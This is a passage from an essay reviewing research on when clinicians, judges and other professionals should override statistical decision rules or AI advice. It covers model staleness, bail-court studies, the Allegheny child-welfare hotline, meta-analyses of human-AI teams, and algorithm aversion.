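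Populations also change over time. Engineers call a rule's loss of accuracy as its data get older "staleness". Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their systems to prevent it, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which researchers built from intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients admitted between 2017 and 2019. Out of 100 of these later patients, 11 would have sepsis. The model would miss one more of those 11 than it would have in its own period, and would raise seven more false alarms among the other 89.

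How fast a model's performance declines depends partly on how its developers build it. In tests on data from a second hospital system, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports that a model trained on a single year's records lost 11.5% of its performance within two years, while one designed to withstand changes in the data over time lost 2.64%. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) adds that performance also declines because clinicians change what they do in response to a model's output, which changes the patterns the model relies on.

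An outdated rule can still be more accurate than the staff who use it. Grove and Meehl argue that if a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies, losing 10% in a new clinic would still leave it ahead. They add that clinicians who trained elsewhere also bring outdated or misplaced experience. But the people using a rule may be the first to notice that something has changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, or the alerts may have been accurate but too numerous for a hospital under strain. Either explanation could justify suspending the alerts for all patients, but neither would justify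 a nurse ignoring the alert for one patient who seemed fine.

Bishop and Trout suggest that keeping a rule up to date will often matter more than working out when to depart from it. That seems right, because an update corrects the forecast for every patient, including those nobody had doubts about.

### When a correct forecast leads to the wrong action

Wang and colleagues describe a student whom a university's model correctly identifies as likely to drop out. The student is planning to move to another city, so extra tutoring would do little good, and an adviser who knows about the move should offer the tutoring to someone else. The model predicts who will leave, but the university wants to help students who would otherwise fail, so the adviser can override the model without claiming to forecast better than it does.

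Jones's formula may have the same weakness. It gives him a 0.75 chance of getting better if the clinic treats him. If his chance without treatment would be 0.70, therapy adds only 0.05. Another patient might have a chance of 0.50 with therapy and 0.10 without it, a gain of 0.40. With a threshold of 0.6, the clinic treats Jones and turns the other patient away, although therapy would help the other patient far more. Staff with good evidence about how patients do without treatment would be justified in departing from the rule in both cases, despite the formula's excellent record at forecasting.

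Some economists have argued that many decisions need only a forecast. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella, which depends on whether it will rain and can't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem of this kind. Setting a higher bail because of a predicted crime can make a crime more likely, for instance, and charging a risky borrower more can make the borrower default. They conclude that any system that decides about individuals by predicting their future should count as illegitimate unless its developer can justify it. Their examples show that a forecast alone is rarely enough to decide what to do. But a judge who sets bail by intuition also affects whether the defendant reoffends, and usually has no better measurement of that effect. To justify an override on this ground, the person deciding needs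 some evidence about what the action will achieve. It isn't enough to point out that the score doesn't measure this, since that is true of nearly every score.

The mismatch can also be between what the developers recorded and what they wanted to find. Wang and colleagues cite research on ImpactPro, a program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest need, but people who have trouble getting to a doctor can be very ill and still have low costs. A nurse who knows such a patient is right to put him forward despite a low score.

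### What the patient wants

Setting the threshold requires judging how bad each mistake is, and the clinic usually does this on the patient's behalf. Suppose Jones would have to give up a night job to attend therapy. For him, a wasted course might be four times as bad as missing out on one that would have worked. His own threshold is then 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. He can accept that his chance of responding is 0.75 and still reasonably decline. This departure from the rule doesn't require private information about how he will respond, and no study of forecasting accuracy could show that he is wrong to decline.

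A person's own wishes justify fewer departures from the rule than they may seem to. A therapist who turns Jones away because "he wouldn't want the disruption" is making another clinical prediction, when he could simply ask Jones. Jones's wishes also can't be the only consideration when other people would be harmed. If he has a 0.55 chance and badly wants therapy, giving him a place may mean refusing a patient with a 0.75 chance. Similarly, a parole board can't use a prisoner's own view of how bad a new crime would be.

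The hardest case is a depressed patient who refuses treatment because nothing seems worth the effort. His refusal reflects what he wants now, but it may also be a symptom of the illness the treatment would relieve. Staff can ask whether he wanted the same thing when he was well, and look for a less demanding treatment he would accept. A better formula wouldn't resolve this, because the disagreement isn't about his chance of recovery.

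### Exceptions and standing defects

One useful test is whether the reason for departing from the rule would also apply to the next patient of the same kind. Glotz's leg will heal, and the table will then be accurate for him again. The nurse's reason for helping the patient with low costs applies to everyone who has trouble reaching a doctor, so the program has a standing defect and the hospital needs a better rule. If the hospital relies on nurses to notice such people instead, it will help only those who happen to have an attentive nurse.

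The sepsis model made by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, was meant to warn doctors early but had a defect of this kind. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, it reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. It had largely learned to detect that doctors already suspected sepsis. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis in a test at a large academic hospital and produced alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Doctors had good reason to distrust it, but ignoring individual alerts did not help the patients it missed.

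Bishop and Trout recommend building proven exceptions into the rule, as long as it stays simple enough to use. They also advise returning to the rule immediately after a justified departure, because each exception weakens the habit of following it. Some exceptions will always be left out, because, as Dawes and colleagues point out, the number of possible intervening events is infinite. A rule that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, for example, could not list everything that might stop him, such as a broken leg, a house fire or a sudden inheritance. Grove and Meehl note that facts which are individually rare may together affect a sizable group of patients.

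### Why people find too many exceptions

Bishop and Trout accept that people should sometimes override even a rule that nobody can explain. But they worry that people do this far too often, and they cite studies in which judges who could depart from a rule predicted less accurately than the rule alone. In their account, two kinds of overconfidence reinforce each other. People are too sure of particular judgements, so they think they have good judgement in general, and this makes them surer of the next judgement.

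People rarely learn from ordinary experience how reliable their judgement is. Bishop and Trout imagine an old philosopher who prides himself on choosing good junior colleagues by interview. His colleagues are impressive, but so were most of the applicants, and he never finds out how the people he rejected would have done. Even clear feedback may not help. In a 1983 study, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked people who bet on football to record their thoughts about the results. They spent more time on their losses than on their wins, mostly explaining that they should have won and had lost because of a fluke.

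People are also good at inventing explanations. Psychologists once blamed autism on mothers who rejected their children, partly because parents of autistic children could remember times when they had not been accepting, as most parents can. Such an explanation makes people feel that they understand the case, and they then feel entitled to overrule a formula that contains no explanation. The staff's theory that Jones will rebel against his therapist is easy to believe for the same reason. If the formula had given him a low score, the staff could have explained just as easily that a man who hates being told what to do will work hard to prove everyone wrong.

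Bishop and Trout advise people to resist overriding a decision rule much more than feels reasonable. They quote Meehl's 1957 advice to depart from a well-tested rule when the situation is as clear as a broken leg and "otherwise, very, very seldom".

The evidence that clinicians should never override a formula is incomplete. Grove and Meehl point out that clinicians disagree with formulas for several reasons. Some have noticed a special fact, while others have given the usual facts the wrong weights or weighed them differently from the day before. Overrides based on special facts could be right more often than not, but the other disagreements would hide this in the overall results. If so, telling clinicians never to override would make their results worse. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

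### Meehl's remedies

Meehl suggested ways to allow for real exceptions without acting on every hunch. One is to add "stop" items to the formula, which are facts that staff list in advance as reasons to set the score aside and discuss the patient. Software can now check for these automatically. For Jones's clinic, the list might include a planned move, a new diagnosis of dementia and a prison sentence about to begin. Because staff write the list before they meet the patient, they can't tailor it to someone they already have doubts about, but it will leave out any exceptions they didn't think of.

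For everything else, staff can record how confident they are at the time of each override, and the clinic can later compare their confidence with the outcomes. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, describe an experiment in which people judged which causes of death were more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. A clinic whose staff are similarly overconfident shouldn't let them override whenever they feel 99% sure. But if overrides made with that much confidence turn out well and those made with less do not, the clinic can use that level of confidence as its threshold.

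Meehl also wanted a tally of each person's overrides and how they turned out, although one therapist may need many years to build up enough cases. The tally would have to include the occasions when the therapist had doubts but followed the formula anyway.

The selective labels problem makes any such tally incomplete. A real clinic could not know that 8 of the 20 rejected patients would have responded, because it would not have treated them. Jones's clinic could collect the missing outcomes by treating everyone above the threshold for a year or two while the staff privately noted whom they would have refused. This would be easy to defend, since the formula recommends therapy for those patients anyway. A parole board would find it much harder to defend releasing men it believed to be dangerous in order to learn how often it was wrong.

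## What overrides achieve in practice

The selective labels problem, which left gaps in the Pennsylvania parole study, is also the main obstacle to finding out whether overrides do any good. In bail courts, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a burglary, so we only learn these outcomes for the defendants judges release. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for testing a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

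Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them get into trouble, a rate of 15%. An algorithm would also have released 80, but only 65 of them are people the judge released. Of those 65, 8 got into trouble. The judge jailed the other 15, so nobody knows whether they would have got into trouble if released. If none of them had, the algorithm's rate would be 8 out of 80, or 10%. If all of them had, it would be 23 out of 80, or 29%. The court's records therefore can't show whether the algorithm would have done better or worse than the judge.

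Judges see things that aren't in the data, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse. If they jail people partly for those reasons, jailed defendants differ from released ones with the same recorded facts. Using the behaviour of released defendants to estimate what jailed ones would have done can therefore fail, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and AI.

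### Learning from lenient judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed the problem by relying on courts' practice of often assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge then receives a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release many more than others. Lenient judges release many defendants whom strict judges would jail, so the team could use those defendants' behaviour to estimate what would have happened if the strict judges had released similar people. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, and for them the team tried a range of assumptions about what they would have done if released.

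The team's algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. A model that imitated the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, just as Goldberg's models of psychologists had done better than the psychologists.

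These figures compare judges with an algorithm that researchers built afterwards. They don't show what happens when a judge reads a recommendation and overrides it.

### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied that situation in a large mid-Atlantic city whose courts had used a risk algorithm since the mid-2000s. They analyzed 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, which the court had assigned almost at random to 62 judges. The algorithm scores each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and separately for the risk of missing court. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode it in 18% of cases.

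Some of those overrides may occur only because a judge is more lenient than the algorithm's designers. Releasing 95% of defendants will probably lead to more misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) than releasing 84%, even if the judge and the algorithm rank defendants' risk identically. The team therefore compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. Any difference in misconduct then comes from how they rank defendants by risk, rather than from the judge's leniency.

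To estimate how the algorithm would have performed, the team needed to know how often people below a given score would commit misconduct if the court released them all. The team could measure this rate directly from a judge who released every such person, but few judges do. The team therefore plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, fitted a line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The extension was short because the most lenient judges released more than 95% of all their defendants. Without the random assignment, the team could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

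About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 10% did better. At the judges' existing release rates, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The 2.4 points and the 69% come from the 2023 working paper. In the abstract of the journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025, *Review of Economic Studies*) report the same 90% and 10% and state that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

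The comparison with random release is the least certain of these results, because the margin of error around 69% runs from about 41% to 97%. The algorithm itself was only slightly better than chance, so doing worse than chance is also less damning than it sounds. The team estimated a misconduct rate of 14.7% if the court released everybody, which is also the rate to expect from random release, and 13.8% if it released only the people the algorithm recommended.

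Among the people judges actually released, the rate was 15.9%. If these figures are exact, the jailed defendants would have had a rate of only about 9%, which would mean the judges jailed safer people than they released. But the 9% depends on a small difference between two larger numbers, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 21%. Releasing everybody would still increase total misconduct, from about 13 to about 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would be free to commit it.

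The evidence that judges differ in skill is stronger. To test for luck, the team split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose earlier cases predicted that they would do one point worse than the algorithm did about 0.7 points worse, on average, in their later cases. If the differences had been luck, results in the first half would not have predicted results in the second.

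### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into two groups because the figure for any one judge was too noisy to rely on. The weaker group contained judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contained the rest. The misconduct rate averaged 3.5 points above the algorithm's for the weaker judges and 1.5 points below it for the stronger judges.

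The stronger judges did not override the algorithm less often. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree did not distinguish the groups either. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but the team tested many characteristics and only this background made a clear difference, so it may be a coincidence.

Both groups also treated the recorded facts in almost the same way. The team built a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts the algorithm had, and the two models had nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly higher than the algorithm's. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, while the stronger judges did better than theirs, so the stronger judges must have been getting something useful from facts the algorithm didn't have.

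The judges' paperwork included details that the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's address, a fuller description of the charge and any warning from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges were much less likely than the stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither is strongly related to risk. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult and people with an officer's warning, although both predict misconduct. These differences explained only a small part of the gap in results between the weaker and stronger judges.

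Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. In the four shifts after they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed. When the team asked the judges what they considered in setting money bail, the weaker group put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger group put far more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

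Bail and other release conditions complicate these results. The team counted defendants who couldn't pay their bail as detained, so a judge who overestimated what a defendant could pay might have jailed someone they meant to release. Weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than stronger judges, who made more use of other conditions, including drug and alcohol requirements (by 9 points) and supervision (by 13 points). If those conditions keep people out of trouble, part of what looks like skill at prediction is skill at choosing conditions. Courts would still want judges with that skill, but the algorithm could not have matched them on it because its recommendation was mainly about whom to release.

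### Aims that the score leaves out

Judges might object that they weren't trying to minimise misconduct. A judge may know that a defendant is risky but release him because he has children at home. If an evaluation leaves out such reasons, a deliberate choice can look like a bad forecast. Economists call this the "omitted payoff" problem.

The researchers in both bail studies chose their setting partly to limit this problem. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges may legally consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. The judges might still have cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so the team repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

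They also compared judges with the algorithm within groups of defendants, divided by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge. Comparing decisions only among young defendants, for example, avoids penalising judges for being deliberately lenient to the young. In every group, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A concern for racial fairness didn't explain the results either. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants of equal risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

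These checks can't rule out every private aim. They would miss sympathy for defendants with sick parents, for example, because the data don't identify those defendants. But a judge with such an aim would be acting outside the law, and the aim would have to be common among the 62 judges to explain so large a result.

The objection is much stronger for sentencing, where the law allows judges to consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. A judge may think a 19-year-old is less blameworthy than a 40-year-old and give him a shorter sentence, knowing that young offenders reoffend more. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but the state did not get the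 gain in public safety that the tool's designers had expected. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that judges also relied on the tool less over time.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert, fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter and reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended as often as released ones with the same score, so the selective labels problem affects this estimate. Even if the estimate is right, whether the judges' overrides were mistakes depends on how much extra crime is acceptable for the sake of less imprisonment. The legislature had mainly wanted less imprisonment, which gives some reason to say that the judges frustrated the policy.

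Judges' wider aims don't justify every departure from the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Virginia, a defendant's age, marital status and job predicted more lenient sentences than the tool advised, and that Black defendants got longer ones. A judge could defend considering the first three factors in open court, but not race. Asking judges to state the aim behind an override would at least make it possible to tell these cases apart.

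### A trial in Wisconsin

Researchers in Wisconsin tested the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial score that Wang and colleagues criticised for poor calibration in some places, by showing it to judges in some cases and not in others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the study, which covered 1,891 cases, as the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court. When judges saw the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly strict and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly from those in cases where they did not see it.

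The researchers, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, then compared the judges alone with the tool alone, and the judges did better. The tool more often recommended cash bail for people who would not have reoffended. This does not necessarily contradict the mid-Atlantic result, because the two teams tested different things. Angelova's team adjusted the algorithm to be exactly as lenient as each judge and tested only who ranked defendants better. Ben-Michael's team used the Wisconsin tool's recommendations unchanged, with thresholds that may have been too strict. Judges who overrode the tool could therefore have made better decisions just by being more lenient, without any special insight into individual defendants. If so, the tool was consistently too strict, and the remedy was to change its threshold.

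A second randomised trial of the same assessment has taken place in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses this trial to develop a method for comparing the judge alone, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone.

Studies without random assignment provide weaker evidence, but they found similarly small effects. A review of 22 such studies, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that introducing risk tools was associated with small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing, and that too little is known about when overrides help. The good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them in the United States. The effects are small partly because a tool can't change much if judges ignore it whenever they disagree with it.

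### Recommendations and blame

Judges also have reasons for following or ignoring a recommendation that have little to do with accuracy. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk prediction behind it. Kentucky's bail judges could already see a risk prediction for each defendant. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation, based on the same predictions, not to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. If judges cared only about the predictions, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

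Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for those defendants. Some of the rise could have come from judges who had ignored the predictions until the new policy required them to look. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright put the effect of the recommendation itself at 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. Albright also checked people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, because judges could have learned little from their scores. For them, decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

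Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge from some of the blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation shares the blame with whoever designed it, while a judge who overrode it takes all the blame. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the law, because they took it as a statement of what the legislature wanted.

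Officials are also blamed unevenly because of selective labels. The public can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can identify a jailed defendant who would have behaved well. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers could recommend an override to the judge if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The officers may have spotted real dangers, but one would also expect this pattern from people who can get into trouble only for mistaken releases.

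Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, though it should have fallen a little if overrides usually do harm. However, the change in the judges' behaviour was brief and concerned only high-risk defendants, so any benefit may have been too small to detect.

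A court can therefore reduce overrides without making judges better at deciding which ones to make. The reduction may also be uneven. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes an earlier study of Kentucky in which Albright found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after the policy began.

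### Employers, doctors and a child-welfare hotline

Studies outside the courts have mostly found the same thing as the bail research. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) on managers who could override a job test when hiring. Managers who made more overrides ended up with worse employees. If they had been good at spotting talent, those who made more overrides should have ended up with better employees.

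A 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues looked at how doctors follow guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors have good reason to depart from the guidelines when a patient stands to gain unusually much or little from treatment. But most departures did not match any measurable difference of that kind, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. The doctors might still have been responding to something the researchers couldn't measure. A 2022 study by Finkelstein and colleagues gives that possibility some support. It found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. But doctors may also just trust themselves more, and the lower rate alone doesn't show that they do better.

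Overrides in pricing and stock control have often lowered overall performance, but stock control also offers a clearer case of useful ones. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes research on store managers who adjusted an automatic system's orders to account for what it cost their staff to handle the goods, a real concern that the system left out.

The best-documented success is the Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline with the faulty risk scores. From August 2016, the hotline's software gave each call a score from 1 to 20. It also flagged the cases with the highest risk that a child would have to leave home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the change. Workers investigated 66% of the flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

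Workers were even better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

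The 2022 version adds some cautions. The glitch did not strike at random, so cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. The evidence that workers resisted mistaken flags is thin, since there were only 41 such cases. A comparison with similar unflagged cases suggests that the mistaken flags may have led some workers to open needless investigations. The workers' choices also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. If the county had investigated the calls with the highest scores, it would have looked into 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the rest. With workers deciding, the figures were 62% and 53%.

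The hotline study is good evidence for keeping someone in a position to notice when a tool malfunctions. It is weaker evidence that workers can improve on a tool that works properly, because much of what they did was bring decisions closer to the score that such a tool would have displayed.

### What the person knew

The hotline workers had much more information that the rule lacked than the bail judges did. The workers had heard the call and could open the family's records, which many of them had learned to read before the score existed. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, and most of the information they had that the rule lacked was a few extra lines on the same page as the score. Angelova and colleagues note that the hearing lasted less than five minutes, the defendant appeared by video link, and the judge typically asked no questions.

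This largely explains why most of those judges did badly. Little of the extra information met the conditions Meehl set for ignoring a statistical table. An out-of-state address is an objective fact but only loosely connected with missing court, and a homicide charge against one defendant is unrelated to the next defendant.

Extra information can't be the whole explanation, though, because the stronger judges read the same reports as the weaker ones. They did better because they gave weight to the lines that mattered and ignored the others. Some of their advantage could therefore be built into the algorithm. For instance, the court already records the pretrial officers' warnings and could test whether adding them improves the score. Mental health and drug use, which judges mentioned in the survey, would be harder to add because someone would first have to assess every defendant in the same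 way.

Until then, a court that wanted to let only its better judges override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. The judges in the study had an average of about 610 cases each, but Angelova and colleagues found that the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show which ones were better than the algorithm.

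## Professionals who receive AI advice

The risk scores that judges see in bail cases are based on a few facts in a defendant's record, but many newer AI systems use the same X-ray, heart recording or case history as the professional they advise. A radiologist who disagrees with such a system often cannot point to a fact it lacked, as in the broken-leg case, because both used the same image. The radiologist then has to decide how much weight to give the AI's answer.

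### Three scores

Suppose a doctor gets 70 diagnoses in 100 right alone and 80 with advice from an AI system. The advice has helped the doctor, but if the system alone would have got 90 right, patients would have received ten more correct diagnoses without the doctor's involvement. Researchers therefore need to score the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Complementarity, which means that the pair does better than either alone, is harder to achieve than an improvement on the unaided person.

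Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an earlier study that gave people equally accurate AI advice on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 90%. The advice improved people's accuracy in both tasks, but people with the AI outperformed the AI alone only in identifying birds.

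In both tasks, people and AI together could have done better than either alone. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on the same hotel review about 12% of the time, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 88%. The same calculation gives 95% for the birds, and the participants came close to that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. The people judging reviews were right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding who was right when they disagreed with the AI.

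### A hundred and six experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, on which 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

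That average combines two opposite results. The pair outperformed both the person and the AI by 0.46 when the person was more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so in the second group they lost accuracy by departing from the AI's more accurate advice, as most of the bail judges did.

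The type of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better party alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (by 0.27) and slightly better when writing or creating something (by 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference on average.

Part of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact. When researchers use the higher of two measured scores as the standard, that score tends to be inflated by chance. This probably can't explain a gap as large as 0.54, but it could account for some of the overall gap of 0.23. The experiments are also old by AI standards, and few tested anything like current language models. If the pattern still holds, better AI will make complementarity rarer, because there will be fewer tasks on which the person outperforms the AI.

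Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical experiment lasted one session, with 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

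When people got feedback, the pairs did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.12, compared with a shortfall of 0.17 when people got none. The difference is uncertain, since its margin of error just includes zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 where people got feedback and a loss of 0.31 where they didn't. This fits the older learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, in which people's judgement didn't improve when they were told only the outcomes.

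However, only 24 results come from people who had both explanations and feedback, and no experiment compared feedback with no feedback on the same task. Tasks where researchers can easily give feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues accept that only new experiments can show whether feedback causes the improvement.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a professional who takes AI advice seriously can combine it badly with their own opinion. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI lacked, such as the patient's history. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters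 of the radiologists, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.

The radiologists responded to the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, even though both came largely from the same image.

An invented example illustrates these mistakes. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow on an X-ray is six times as common among those who have it. The odds start at 1 to 9, so a radiologist who notices the shadow should raise them to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The AI then flags the patient, and its flags are also six times as common among patients with the disease. If the AI has detected a separate sign, the odds rise sixfold again to 36 to 9, a probability of 80%. If it has only detected the same shadow, the probability stays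 at 40%.

A radiologist who treats every AI flag as separate evidence, but gives it only half its proper weight, multiplies the odds by the square root of six. The resulting probability is 62%, whether the AI found something new or the same shadow the radiologist had already seen. That is too low in the first case and too high in the second. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first error but make the second one worse.

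Double-counting was harmful when the AI was uncertain, probably because the same error in the odds changes an uncertain forecast more than a confident one. Suppose the AI has already used everything on the image, but a radiologist treats their own impression of it as new evidence and triples the odds. An AI forecast of 98% rises to 99.3%, which makes no practical difference, but a forecast of 50% rises to 75%, which might be enough to start an unnecessary treatment.

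*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment outside radiology on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, also found that they gave the advice too little weight. Moehring suggests that a slightly less accurate AI could produce better joint results if it used information that the radiologist hadn't seen, because then there would be nothing to count twice. Failing that, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually leave each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, which requires a way to decide which cases go to each.

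### Algorithm aversion

People also turn away from an algorithm because they have seen it fail. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants could stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts and its errors were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

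Any realistic model will make some mistakes, and these give people a reason to abandon it. Staff at Jones's clinic who remember the patients for whom the formula was wrong may go back to their own judgement, even though it is wrong more often.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes research that found the opposite tendency, with lay people giving more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. The two findings are compatible if people start with a good opinion of algorithms but lose much of it when they see mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found reports that clinicians' trust sometimes dropped sharply after they saw an error, even though the AI was performing as well as expected.

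It is harder to show that aversion explains a particular decision. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors examining images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The doctors disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. When they changed their answers after seeing correct advice, 9% of the changes were from right to wrong, and experienced examiners were especially prone to this. The paper suggests algorithm aversion as a possible reason. But a doctor may also reject good advice because they see something different in the image, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

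Long experience with an AI doesn't always make professionals averse to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covered more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others rejected almost none.

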